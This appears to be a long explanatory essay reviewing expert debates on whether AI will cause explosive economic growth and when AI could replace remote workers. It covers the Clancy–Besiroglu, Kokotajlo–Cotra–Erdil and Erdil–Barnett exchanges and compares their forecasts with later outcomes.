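Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI makes nine of those hours instant while the last still needs a person. Output per hour rises tenfold. Better AI cannot raise it further, because only the human hour remains. If AI does the nine hours only ten times faster, the product takes 1.9 hours and output per hour rises 5.3-fold. Even these gains depend on people moving to the remaining work. If AI does half of the tasks and the people who did them stay idle, the other half takes as long as before and production does not speed up.

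Clancy used the same model to explain the twentieth century. If machines take over 1 percent of tasks each year, they free about 1 percent of workers for the remaining tasks. If each task in inventing something new also takes 1 percent more effort every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Growth becomes explosive only if automation goes much faster or reaches every task. Once machines do everything, human labor no longer limits growth, and Besiroglu's loop can run.

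The tenfold limit applies to the level of output, though, while explosive growth is about its rate. A tenfold rise within ten years is 26 percent a year, which meets their definition, but over a century it is 2.3 percent a year. Besiroglu therefore argued that Clancy's case depended on AI automation taking about a century. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades. If slow tasks limit output as strictly as in the example, that step raises output eightfold, or about 7 percent a year over thirty years. That is too slow to count as explosive, so at the pace Besiroglu thought likely, his case depended on slow tasks limiting output less strictly.

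### How far machines can make up for scarce people

Besiroglu argued that a shortage of human work would limit growth less than Clancy expected, because plenty of automated work can partly make up for it. In an interview after the debate, Clancy gave the example of a team that needs to do less searching in the laboratory because it has a better scientific theory. Besiroglu estimated that if AI did 75 percent of tasks, ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. He considered that estimate conservative and expected the number of digital workers to grow at least tenfold.

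Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0, extra automated work cannot make up for missing human work at all. At σ = 1 or more, enough automated work can raise output without limit. In between there is a ceiling. If only people can do a share s of the tasks, all workers move to those tasks, and automated work becomes unlimited and free, the standard model gives a maximum rise in output of

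(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum rise in output at σ = 0 | Maximum rise at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Besiroglu claimed that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if AI could never do a quarter of the tasks. In this formula, that requires an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7. Much of his disagreement with Clancy depends on this elasticity, but neither gave a figure for it in the debate.

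Clancy argues for a low elasticity by pointing out that the world has already applied vast amounts of machine labour to some tasks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that computer chips had brought an astronomical increase in computing power without a noticeable rise in growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes the same comparison: people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence against an elasticity close to 1 but weak evidence against 0.5. If computers took over 5 percent of all tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 would let output rise by at most 11 percent, however fast the chips became, and a rise of that size spread over fifty years would be hard to see in growth statistics.

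Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, while AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once. He added that companies can buy computing power much faster than they can find clever engineers. He said the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown 100-million-fold. These figures are inconsistent, since twenty doublings in a decade give about a million-fold increase. Clancy repeated the 100-million-fold figure and replied that the increase had not made the economy grow faster so far.

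### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Clancy doubted explosive growth mainly because he expected AI to take over tasks slowly, for many reasons. Most jobs involve physical work, and some industries may run short of raw materials. Many jobs leave no written data to learn from, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice. Crops need time to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Professions require licences, and new buildings require permits. People pay to see human performers. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, both sides would use AI against each other without producing more.

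Besiroglu discussed research delays in the most detail. He argued that a company could launch a hundred different rockets at almost the same time instead of redesigning one after each failure. Better-designed experiments would yield more information, and simulations or earlier trial data could replace some experiments. The rocket example is persuasive for engineering, where a company can spend more on hardware to save time. His argument for medicine depends on AI predicting a drug's effects on people well enough to skip some trials, which is much less certain.

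Besiroglu was also not persuaded that a shortage of materials would prevent explosive growth. He said anyone making that argument must show that the material is vital, that even advanced technology could not replace it, and that nobody could increase the supply tenfold. He was less sure about regulation, which he thought might hold AI back. But he argued that the profits would give people strong reasons to remove or get around the rules, and that training costs were falling by about 60 percent a year, which would make restrictions hard to enforce.

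Clancy answered that he did not expect any single obstacle to prevent explosive growth, but thought different obstacles would slow different sectors. Sectors without obstacles might progress explosively, but their products would become cheap and count for little in total output. He also found many of Besiroglu's replies speculative, and said economic models were not suited to forecasting a world so unlike the one they were built for. He doubted that intelligence was powerful enough to foresee such a world, and for the same reason he doubted that AI, even with far more intelligence, could remake the world.

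### Where the debate ended

Clancy granted that growth had accelerated before and that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could produce ideas. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation that accelerates or becomes complete. In his closing statement, he called extreme confidence in explosive growth unwarranted and said a probability between 25 and 75 percent would balance the evidence. Clancy's forecast had not changed, and Besiroglu's had not clearly changed, since his original 65 percent lies inside that range.

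Part of the gap between the forecasts may come from the condition attached to them. Besiroglu gave his 65 percent for a world in which AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Most of Clancy's obstacles are reasons that AI capable of those tasks would be slow to take them over. He could accept Besiroglu's forecast for a rapidly automated economy and still give 10 to 20 percent for a world in which such AI has only been invented.

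Clancy and Besiroglu did not list observations that would distinguish their views. Their agreement about automation suggests one, how fast AI takes over tasks across the economy, but they chose no measure or threshold. Clancy instead proposed that they meet again when output per person has tripled. That would take 55 years at 2 percent annual growth and six years at 20 percent, so the date of the meeting would show who had been right.

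### What they have argued since

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy kept his forecast of a 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive growth and added an argument from poorer countries. If AI gave the United States the blueprints for the next fifty years of technology, the country would be in the position of many poorer countries today, which use technology about fifty years behind America's and can buy the machines and borrow the money. Even the best performers have grown by about 10 percent a year, and none has sustained 20 percent by adopting technology. This is probably his strongest evidence, because it directly tests the obstacles to growth. It doesn't test Besiroglu's loop, since those countries gained better technology without gaining a larger workforce.

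Clancy also said he would take explosive growth more seriously if many sectors adopted AI rapidly, or if scientific teams began to shrink after decades of growth because researchers were giving AI the work they used to give co-authors. He thought adoption was the better indicator. Large language models had already made him less confident, at least about his own work writing literature reviews, which he expected AI to automate before long.

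Besiroglu continued the argument with his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews three reasons to expect explosive growth and nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. As quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the paper defines explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous maximum by 30 percent in a single year. That rate is higher than the one used in the debate, but it no longer has to last a decade.

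By April 2025 Besiroglu had left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he now has a commercial interest in the answer. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, that economists raise bottlenecks without saying how much these would slow growth. He estimated that an advanced AI chip costs about $30,000 and does roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn a wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year. By his reasoning, owners who spent the earnings on more chips could double the economy in about a year.

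The estimate holds only if AI workers still earn human wages once there are billions of them. The model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* shows how much this matters. In that model, growth becomes explosive once AI does just 13 percent of tasks, but the model leaves out bottlenecks. According to the column, with bottlenecks a large stock of AI workers would add less and less to output, and the growth would fade.

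Jones and Tonetti supply the kind of figure Besiroglu had asked for. They fitted a model with bottlenecks (an elasticity of substitution below 1) to the history of automation. In their model, growth accelerates for 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Besiroglu could still object that they fitted the model to machines that each replaced a small part of human work, and he has always maintained that AI will be different.

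## Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil on when AI could replace remote workers, 2023

In November 2023, three forecasters debated how soon AI could do most human work. They were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, invited them and moderated as they wrote to one another for three hours. LessWrong published the transcript as *AI Timelines*.

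Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed mainly about dates, and none of them held the normal-technology view. Erdil was the most skeptical of the three, but even he expected AI to surpass people across the board eventually.

### The two questions

Habryka had Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each draw probability curves for the year AI systems could replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs and the year humanity, or its descendants, will use 1,000 times as much energy as today.

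Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could do remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. The question was when AI *could* do the jobs, so the forecasts don't account for slow diffusion, which is the normal-technology camp's main argument. Erdil did expect some delay in adoption. He thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once.

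Erdil's median date for a thousandfold increase in energy use was 2177. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within three more years, with the thousandfold increase at about that time or shortly afterwards. One reader gave this less than a 0.1 percent chance, noting that energy use had grown only about tenfold in a century. Even Erdil's date requires growth of about 4.6 percent a year for 154 years, twice the average rate of the past century.

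They hardly discussed energy, the question on which they were furthest apart. Erdil said that he was generally skeptical of arguments with wild conclusions. On energy, he said he could imagine a compelling story for either answer and had trouble judging how much such stories should convince him. Kokotajlo replied that models and debates were a better guide to whether a conclusion was true than how wild it sounded. He did not know how to make progress on that disagreement and suggested that they talk about jobs instead. Erdil agreed, and they dropped the energy question after a few messages.

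### Erdil's half trust in compute-based models

Kokotajlo and Cotra forecast AI mainly by forecasting computing power. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when someone would be able to afford it. She treated better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Tom Davidson later extended the approach to include AI systems that speed up research before they can replace researchers. In 2020, Kokotajlo had compared about half a dozen forecasting methods, including polls of AI scientists and extrapolations of world output, and judged the one based on computing power best.

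Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that in thirty years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he would mostly agree with Cotra about remote jobs. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would assume the long timescales appropriate for a technology that people believe is possible but have no concrete plan for building.

Erdil's 40-year median combines these two cases. He put a one-third chance on AGI taking more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance on more than 175. A forecast like Cotra's leaves little probability beyond 75 years, so almost all of that third must come from the half in which the models are wrong. This implies that, in that half, he saw about a two-thirds chance of AGI taking more than 75 years. He warned that his median world was not very representative of the outcomes he considered plausible.

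Cotra thought 50 percent was too low because the idea that more computing power leads to AGI covers many routes, from agents built on language models to simulations of evolution. She also argued that recent years should have moved anyone previously undecided strongly towards the view that AI becomes more interesting as computing power grows, and away from the view that it stays dull until somebody has a deep insight. Erdil replied that he, too, expected more computing power to make AI more interesting, even in worlds where it never leads to AGI. He therefore considered the recent progress likely either way, and only weak evidence about the question that divided them.

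Erdil also gave an example of how he could be wrong without knowing it. Cotra's report used the computation performed by evolution as an upper limit on what AGI would need, and he had thought this limit was sound. He later noticed that it ignored a selection effect, since only a planet where evolution had produced intelligence would have anyone to make the estimate. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he had missed it, and he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. This is a fair reason for modesty, but it gave Cotra and Kokotajlo no specific claim to rebut.

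### Whether AI arrives before cheap computing runs out

In 2023 AI companies could still train much larger models just by buying more of the chips already available, a situation the participants called a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, companies would need more data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and progress would slow.

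Cotra gave about a 25 percent chance that AI able to replace 99 percent of remote jobs would arrive before this point. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Habryka observed that the overhang exaggerates differences between medians. People who think cheap increases in computation will be enough expect AGI within a few years, while people who think they will fall somewhat short expect it much later, and neither group thinks the dates in between are likely. A modest disagreement about how much computation AGI needs can therefore move a median by a decade.

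Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's had been, partly because he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. Another reason was his view of how an AI might learn long tasks. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, and Cotra's report had treated long training tasks as a serious possibility. Kokotajlo thought 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each, might be enough. If each prediction counts as about one second, the long tasks add another 100 trillion seconds, which only doubles the computation. If the 100 trillion examples instead averaged a million seconds each, training would take a million times as much computation as next-moment prediction alone.

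By the time of the dialogue, Cotra mostly agreed with him on both points. She found her remaining difference with Kokotajlo hard to argue about. She gave his scenario a 25 percent chance and he gave it 50 percent. She said this amounted to a single bit of evidence that one of them saw and the other did not, and "it's easy to find one bit somewhere." She was counting the doubling of the probability; in odds, the gap is 1.6 bits. Either way, it is small compared with the gap between their medians of 4 and 13 years.

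Cotra later gave a 15 percent probability to Erdil's median scenario or a slower one. Erdil by definition gave that range about 50 percent, so they differed by 2.5 bits in log odds. Cotra found both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's scenarios plausible, and she gave 60 percent to the futures between them.

### Learning from a few examples

Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would soon learn new things as people do. Cotra gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could translate a sentence from English to French after seeing a few examples in its prompt. But it already knew both languages from training, and the examples only showed it which task to do. GPT-4 was better and could pick up new party games, but she still rated this skill as far below human level, while its coding was superhuman in many respects. Erdil added that, according to several reports, GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe.

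Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, but with the same kind of brain they now build rockets and run companies. Cotra, who borrowed this comparison from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw no such transfer of ability in language models. She leaned slightly towards thinking it would not appear within ten years.

Erdil and Cotra drew different conclusions from this shared doubt. Erdil saw poor transfer as one of the main reasons AI would not replace people throughout the economy or greatly accelerate AI research. Cotra thought AI could accelerate research without good transfer, because companies would train it directly on research engineering. She compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct. The AI might fail at many small things outside its training, so she thought its makers would need larger models or more tedious adjustment than Kokotajlo expected.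 He accepted the comparison but expected the adjustment to go quickly.

Cotra then proposed testing whether an AI trained to learn unfamiliar video games, using only genres such as platform games and puzzle adventures, could become decent at its first shooter after an hour of play. Erdil said that success in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view. Cotra said that extreme transfer would move her towards Kokotajlo's dates. It was not a crux for Kokotajlo, who already expected AI research to accelerate without it.

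### What a tenfold engineer is worth

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. At first, he wrote, each researcher would have something like a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed and sometimes made dumb mistakes. Later, a million AI agents would do research 10 to 100 times faster than people, while the humans watched. He estimated that his team, which was then developing new capabilities at OpenAI, could go about ten times as fast with an AI engineer that did a remote colleague's work at ten times the speed.

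Habryka doubted that faster engineers would bring AGI much closer. He argued that if most progress comes from more computing power, engineers cannot help much, because they do not speed up chip production. Kokotajlo answered that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms, and that only this half would go ten times as fast. Total progress would then be 5.5 times as fast. He later used similar arithmetic in *AI 2027*.

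Erdil estimated that algorithmic progress normally doubles effective computing every year, and the other two agreed. Ten times that rate would be ten doublings a year, or a thousandfold gain, if new ideas did not become harder to find. Kokotajlo thought enough easy improvements remained to start with, and that AI could later reach the hard ones that would take human scientists decades.

Cotra agreed that research would speed up but thought tenfold was a lot. She thought a system that seemed able to do an OpenAI engineer's job would not produce that speedup immediately. Companies would first have to integrate the system and reorganize their work around it, after which the speedup would reach tenfold and eventually a hundredfold. She was cautious because impressive lab results had repeatedly produced less economic value than she expected. The useful products she had expected in 2021 had arrived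 in 2023.

This delay had also surprised Kokotajlo, but he blamed the work of turning a model into a product. He thought AI companies would use their own AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did, and Cotra agreed. Erdil, who disagreed with Kokotajlo most, thought that doubling the speed of AI research was at least as hard as raising AI's annual economic value from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

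### Adding years or multiplying them

Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. All three thought forecasts should allow for it. Kokotajlo proposed adding about three years. Erdil preferred to multiply the estimate, which was his default for any project unless he had a strong field-specific reason to do otherwise.

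Adding three years to an initial guess and doubling it give similar results for short forecasts but not for long ones. A guess of two years becomes five or four, while a guess of twenty becomes 23 or 40.

Kokotajlo argued that Hofstadter's law describes the planning fallacy, in which people imagine a series of steps and underestimate how long each will take, and that it does not apply to extrapolated trends. Nobody halves the slope of the trend in computer chip improvement to allow for unforeseen trouble. He thought only the scenarios with late dates rested on trends, so he stretched only the early ones. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and had doubled that time to reach 2027. He found it very implausible that he should add another fifteen years.

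This is a good argument for any quantity with a measured trend, but in 2023 there was no long-running trend in AI's ability to replace remote workers. Computing power had one, though using it to forecast a competent remote worker meant imagining the steps in between, and forecasts made that way are prone to the planning fallacy.

Cotra had said that when people ask whether AGI is four years away or more, almost every doubt points towards "more". Erdil asked why the same reasoning did not apply to twenty years. Cotra replied that this was not a crazy view, but that history has many more examples of large, difficult changes to society over twenty years than over four.

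### Six stages towards AGI

Finally, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario that ended in superintelligence in 2026. He asked Cotra and Erdil to estimate the probability of AGI by 2027, first as things stood and then assuming each stage of the scenario had come true.

| Stage and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 that can also use a mouse and keyboard (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
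| 2. The same model as a popular assistant that works on its own in the background (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model that plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. A dependable assistant that keeps learning; AI researchers say they are twice as productive (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. A version that does practically all the AI research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
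| 6. Superintelligence (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's forecast rose at every stage because she found the whole scenario plausible and was mainly unsure how much extra computing and effort each stage would take. Four stages of rapid progress would have left Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreeing about as much as before. Erdil's forecast rose from 6 to 30 percent, but Kokotajlo's moved about as far in odds, so the gap between them went from 4.0 to 4.4 bits of log odds.

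Erdil's jump to 95 percent at stage five surprised Cotra. Erdil had taken "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that the AI was running the company. He said that if it could do only the research, he might raise his forecast a little or not at all, and that he did not expect to see such a system. Cotra saw no reason why an AI that does AI research on its own should be able to do everything else. They discovered this disagreement only minutes before the conversation ended, though it matters because an intelligence explosion needs only an AI that can do AI research.

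Erdil objected that the stages were too vague for anyone to decide later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the exercise worthwhile.

### Erdil's median world against the record

Erdil had described a future he considered typical, in which training runs would grow for five to ten years, to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ calculations, until supply shortages slowed them. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten. AI would be valuable in the way the technology industry already was, but it would not transform the economy, because it would still lose track of long chains of reasoning, struggle to debug complicated code and lack a sense of which research was promising.

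The gold medal came in July 2025, twenty months after Erdil guessed it would take sixty. His guess of late 2028 was still closer than those of the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

Erdil was further off on revenue. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the dialogue on LessWrong and pointed out that OpenAI had earned about $4 billion in 2024 and that such revenues were tripling every year. On that trend a company would reach $30 billion in 2026. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and *The Business Times* put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month. Both figures are higher than Erdil had expected for 2033, though they project recent sales over a full year and are not yet a year's earnings.

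If everything ran three times as fast as Erdil expected, his 40-year estimate would shrink to about 13 years, Cotra's original median. In early 2025 he shortened it only to 30. He acknowledged that revenue in particular had surprised him, but he thought the abilities needed to replace a worker, acting independently and staying coherent over long stretches, had improved at about the rate he expected. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2023, when he predicted medals and revenue for a world in which AI still could not do ordinary jobs. His reasoning also implies that his forecasts that came true early were not good tests of his longer one.

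### What became of Kokotajlo's scenario

Greenblatt thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but said he was unsure what Kokotajlo had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the six stages had been a thought experiment and that his real median for AGI was 2027, about a year later than in the scenario. AI had done better in 2024 than he expected on tests of independent work, but new large models had come more slowly. He kept his median at 2027, though he later pushed it back.

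In 2026 Kokotajlo returned to the dialogue and wrote that the world was roughly at stage four, a few months late. The main exception was continuous learning, because companies were instead retraining their models about once a month. One reader doubted that people other than programmers were treating AI as a coworker, and Kokotajlo conceded that stage three was arguably a better description.

A reply to Kokotajlo suggested that his dates fit well if each waiting time is multiplied by 1.7. According to the reply, stage two arrived in the second quarter of 2025 and stage three in the fourth. Both dates are three quarters later than in Kokotajlo's scenario, so adding nine months to all his dates fits at least as well. Adding nine months puts superintelligence in the second quarter of 2027, while multiplying by 1.7 puts it in the third quarter of 2028, and two loosely dated stages are not enough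 evidence to tell which rule is right.

The same discussion allows a rare check on whether people can predict how they will change their minds, which the crux scores of Rosenberg and colleagues depend on. A commenter noted that if stage four had arrived, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil should be giving 90, 75 and 30 percent to AGI within about two and a half years, and that all three were probably lower. Erdil confirmed that he was. He no longer remembered how he had understood stage four, but supposed he had pictured something more impressive. He placed actual progress at the 75th to 80th percentile of the speeds he had thought possible in 2023, and it would have had to be above the 90th to justify 30 percent. He also said that he had consistently been too pessimistic about the pace of progress because he had allowed for scaling to run into an obstacle, but that his complaint about vague stages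 had proved correct.

### Cotra's change of mind

Cotra's forecast changed the most. By early 2025 her dates were close to Greenblatt's, which were about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. Around the time of the dialogue she had started a programme to fund tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to be halfway to mastering these tests by the end of 2024 and to master them in 2026, but it seemed on track to do so in early 2025, about twice as fast.

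One reader objected that, in tests, OpenAI's o1 and other models had failed all ten attempts at almost every hacking task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter thought those times probably came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary specialist might need hours. Others doubted that, and the argument ended without agreement.

However, Cotra had expected an assistant that could book flights and reserve restaurants well enough for her to use before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, and it had not appeared. Skeptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter, had been arguing that AI's unreliability would delay its effects for a long time, and she now took that more seriously because AI was still almost useless in her own work. She wrote that if the assistant had arrived as well, her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave its absence little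 weight because he had always expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, and he thought the intelligence explosion itself would make AI reliable.

Kokotajlo and Erdil found one test that might settle more of their disagreement. Kokotajlo reported that, over dinner some time after the dialogue, they discussed his many ideas for machine learning experiments. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of these experiments for him within four years, leaving him to design them and interpret the results. Erdil thought it probably would not be able to within fifteen. If it happens within four years, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it does not, Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's. The four years have not yet passed.

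## Erdil and Barnett's debate inside Epoch AI, 2025

Ege Erdil, who expected the slowest progress of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue on remote work, returned to the subject in March 2025 with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI. Their conversation was released on the organisation's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, as *Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?* Barnett said that Erdil had the most conservative forecasts on the staff and that his own were probably close to the most aggressive. Both have since left Epoch AI.

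Erdil and Barnett both expected AI to transform the economy eventually, and they reasoned from the same data on computing power and the same economic theory of growth. They disagreed about how well progress so far predicts when that will happen.

### The medians

Erdil and Barnett compared their median dates for when US output would grow more than 5 percent a year for a couple of years in a row. Growth at the time was 2 to 2.5 percent. Erdil's median was roughly 2060 and Barnett's was roughly 2035 to 2040. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was then talking about AI on a par with Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027. Barnett said his view was about as far from Amodei's as Erdil's was from his own.

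Barnett's median for growth of 30 percent was 20 years or slightly more, although he expected AI capable of producing it within 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. The dates differ because of his doubts about the economics. Even if an AI could do everything as well as a person and ran on modest computing power, he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that growth would exceed 30 percent. His median date for the growth is therefore when he is 63 to 71 percent sure of having the AI (50 divided by 80, or by 70), which is later than when he is 50 percent sure of having it. Clancy, who gave explosive growth a 10 to 20 percent chance even with such AI, would have no median date.

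Erdil gave the near future more probability than his median alone would suggest. He estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, or 20 to 25 percent if forecasts based on computing power were basically sound. He and Barnett agreed that a transformation was more likely in the next five years than in any other five-year period, because companies could not keep increasing computing power so fast for much longer. Erdil spread the rest of his probability over many decades.

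### Ordinary work instead of genius

Both men thought Amodei's description of future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was misleading. They expected most of the value to come from AI that does ordinary jobs throughout the economy, such as making things, organising labour and maintaining equipment. Biologists and mathematicians earn a very small share of national income. Erdil thought science depended on perhaps hundreds of other inputs, so automating mathematics alone would not speed it up much.

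Some people reply that researchers are worth far more than their pay because everyone benefits from their discoveries. Erdil did not believe the gap was that large. Barnett added that a company cannot charge for benefits that go to everyone, so it would have little reason to spend most of its chips on biology. His point is much weaker for an AI company's research on improving its own models, which an intelligence explosion depends on, because the company keeps much of the benefit.

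Erdil also doubted that adding more brilliant researchers would speed up research very much. The Duke of Wellington supposedly said that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. Erdil argued that once researchers have learned what they can from the existing data, they have to wait for experiments. He pointed out that Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus around the same time, because better astronomical observations and the growing use of artillery had made people ask the questions it answers. Similarly, Edison's light bulb was a simple idea, and the hard part was getting others to invest in the infrastructure that homes needed to use it.

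Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity similarly. But Erdil and Barnett still expect unprecedented growth eventually, because they share Besiroglu's view that AI adds workers as well as ideas.

Erdil thought that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would have to keep track of long projects, direct a research programme and often handle equipment, so it would already be close to doing all remote work. This explains the answer that had surprised Cotra in 2023. But in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) had listed the abstract reasoning parts of science, including AI research, among the first tasks he expected AI to automate. Both statements can be true if automating those parts alone would speed up research only slightly, which Epoch researchers later debated with Forethought.

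Erdil and Barnett disagreed with most economists too. Erdil recalled a much-cited estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by 0.5 or 0.6 percent over ten years. His own median was about 5 percent by 2030, roughly ten times as much in half the time. He thought Acemoglu had assumed that AI would improve only a little, a method that ten years earlier would have produced forecasts about labelling images. A newsletter issue from Epoch AI describes the opposite method, reasoning from first principles, and names Ray Kurzweil as the best-known person to use it. In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, combined it with the trend in chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

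Erdil and Barnett spent much of the second half agreeing about AI risk. They argued that AI systems with different values need not go to war with people, because wars usually happen when the sides can't make binding agreements, disagree about who would win or refuse to compromise over something sacred. They also thought it suspicious that people who expect extinction reach that conclusion by many different arguments, and that economists who expect little from AI do the same. This is a weak objection, since several independent arguments can support a true conclusion, but neither guest defended the people they criticised.

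### Fast progress in mathematics, slow progress in agency

In five years, language models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in programming contests, and they had improved about as fast at mathematics. They had improved much more slowly at what Erdil called agency, which means carrying out a plan, changing it when circumstances change and doing simple things competently. Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, though its training data included many guides to the game. Models that ended up somewhere unexpected often concluded that the game was broken. Barnett had seen similar behaviour from Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It could get stuck on a page because the button it needed was not labelled "next".

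Erdil's other examples came from Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. In one puzzle, a model has to find a password in a folder of numbered files, and each command costs a dollar. According to the instructions, if a file is empty, all files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if it were in any other, the next file would be empty and the rule would be false. Even models trained for reasoning opened files at random. In another puzzle, the password is in one of ten files, chosen at random, and is worth three dollars. Opening one file costs a dollar and brings in 30 cents on average, and searching until the password is found costs more than five dollars on average. The best choice is not to play, but the models usually played.

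Barnett agreed that these were real failures but expected most of them to disappear within a few years. Critics had kept proposing tests that models soon passed. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models went from little better than guessing to beating graduate students in about a year. Erdil replied that the new puzzles replacing the old ones were no harder for people, so he could not extrapolate a trend from the number solved.

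Barnett then proposed a different way to extrapolate. AI had mastered game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains remained, AI might master them all within 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that mastering those three domains had taken about nine orders of magnitude more computing power, a billionfold increase, while he expected only a little more than three further orders by 2030. At that rate, the added computing power would be enough for one more domain this decade. Erdil expected another breakthrough as large as mathematical reasoning by then, but guessed that it would not be agency.

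Barnett called this a very good point. He also argued that small economic effects so far don't imply small effects later, because a worker needs many abilities at once and gaining the last missing one could release most of the value. Erdil agreed. They still disagreed about how many abilities were missing, and neither had a way to count them. Erdil assumed there were many. People had once thought that questions about how objects move and balance, a favourite test of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would be decisive, but models had become good at them without transforming the economy.

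Barnett thought much of the disagreement depended on how well abilities transfer between tasks, which Cotra and Erdil had discussed in 2023. Erdil was more than 80 percent confident that the models of 2025 could become capable agents if given a trillion tokens (fragments of words) recording AI systems making and carrying out plans, but nobody had such data. Barnett suggested recording people at work, training models on the recordings, and then letting the models practise and learn from their successes. Erdil called this probably the most promising route. The cost of producing that data is a much more practical question than the number of abilities still missing, but neither of them tried to estimate that cost.

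### The argument from Moravec's paradox

Erdil thought agency would be hard because of an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers do well at checkers and intelligence tests but cannot match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to improve the older skills. Erdil turns this into a method of forecasting:

1. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Over the billion seconds before a person turns 30, this comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations.
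2. The best AI systems already use more computation than that and far more data, yet they are worse than people at many things. For those things, the brain must have better algorithms.
3. The human genome is far too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution can only have improved the brain's design and the way it learns.
4. It will have done so most for skills that are very old and that helped people survive and reproduce.
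5. Strong selection leaves little variation. If people differ little in a skill, evolution has probably optimised it, and AI will find it hard to match.

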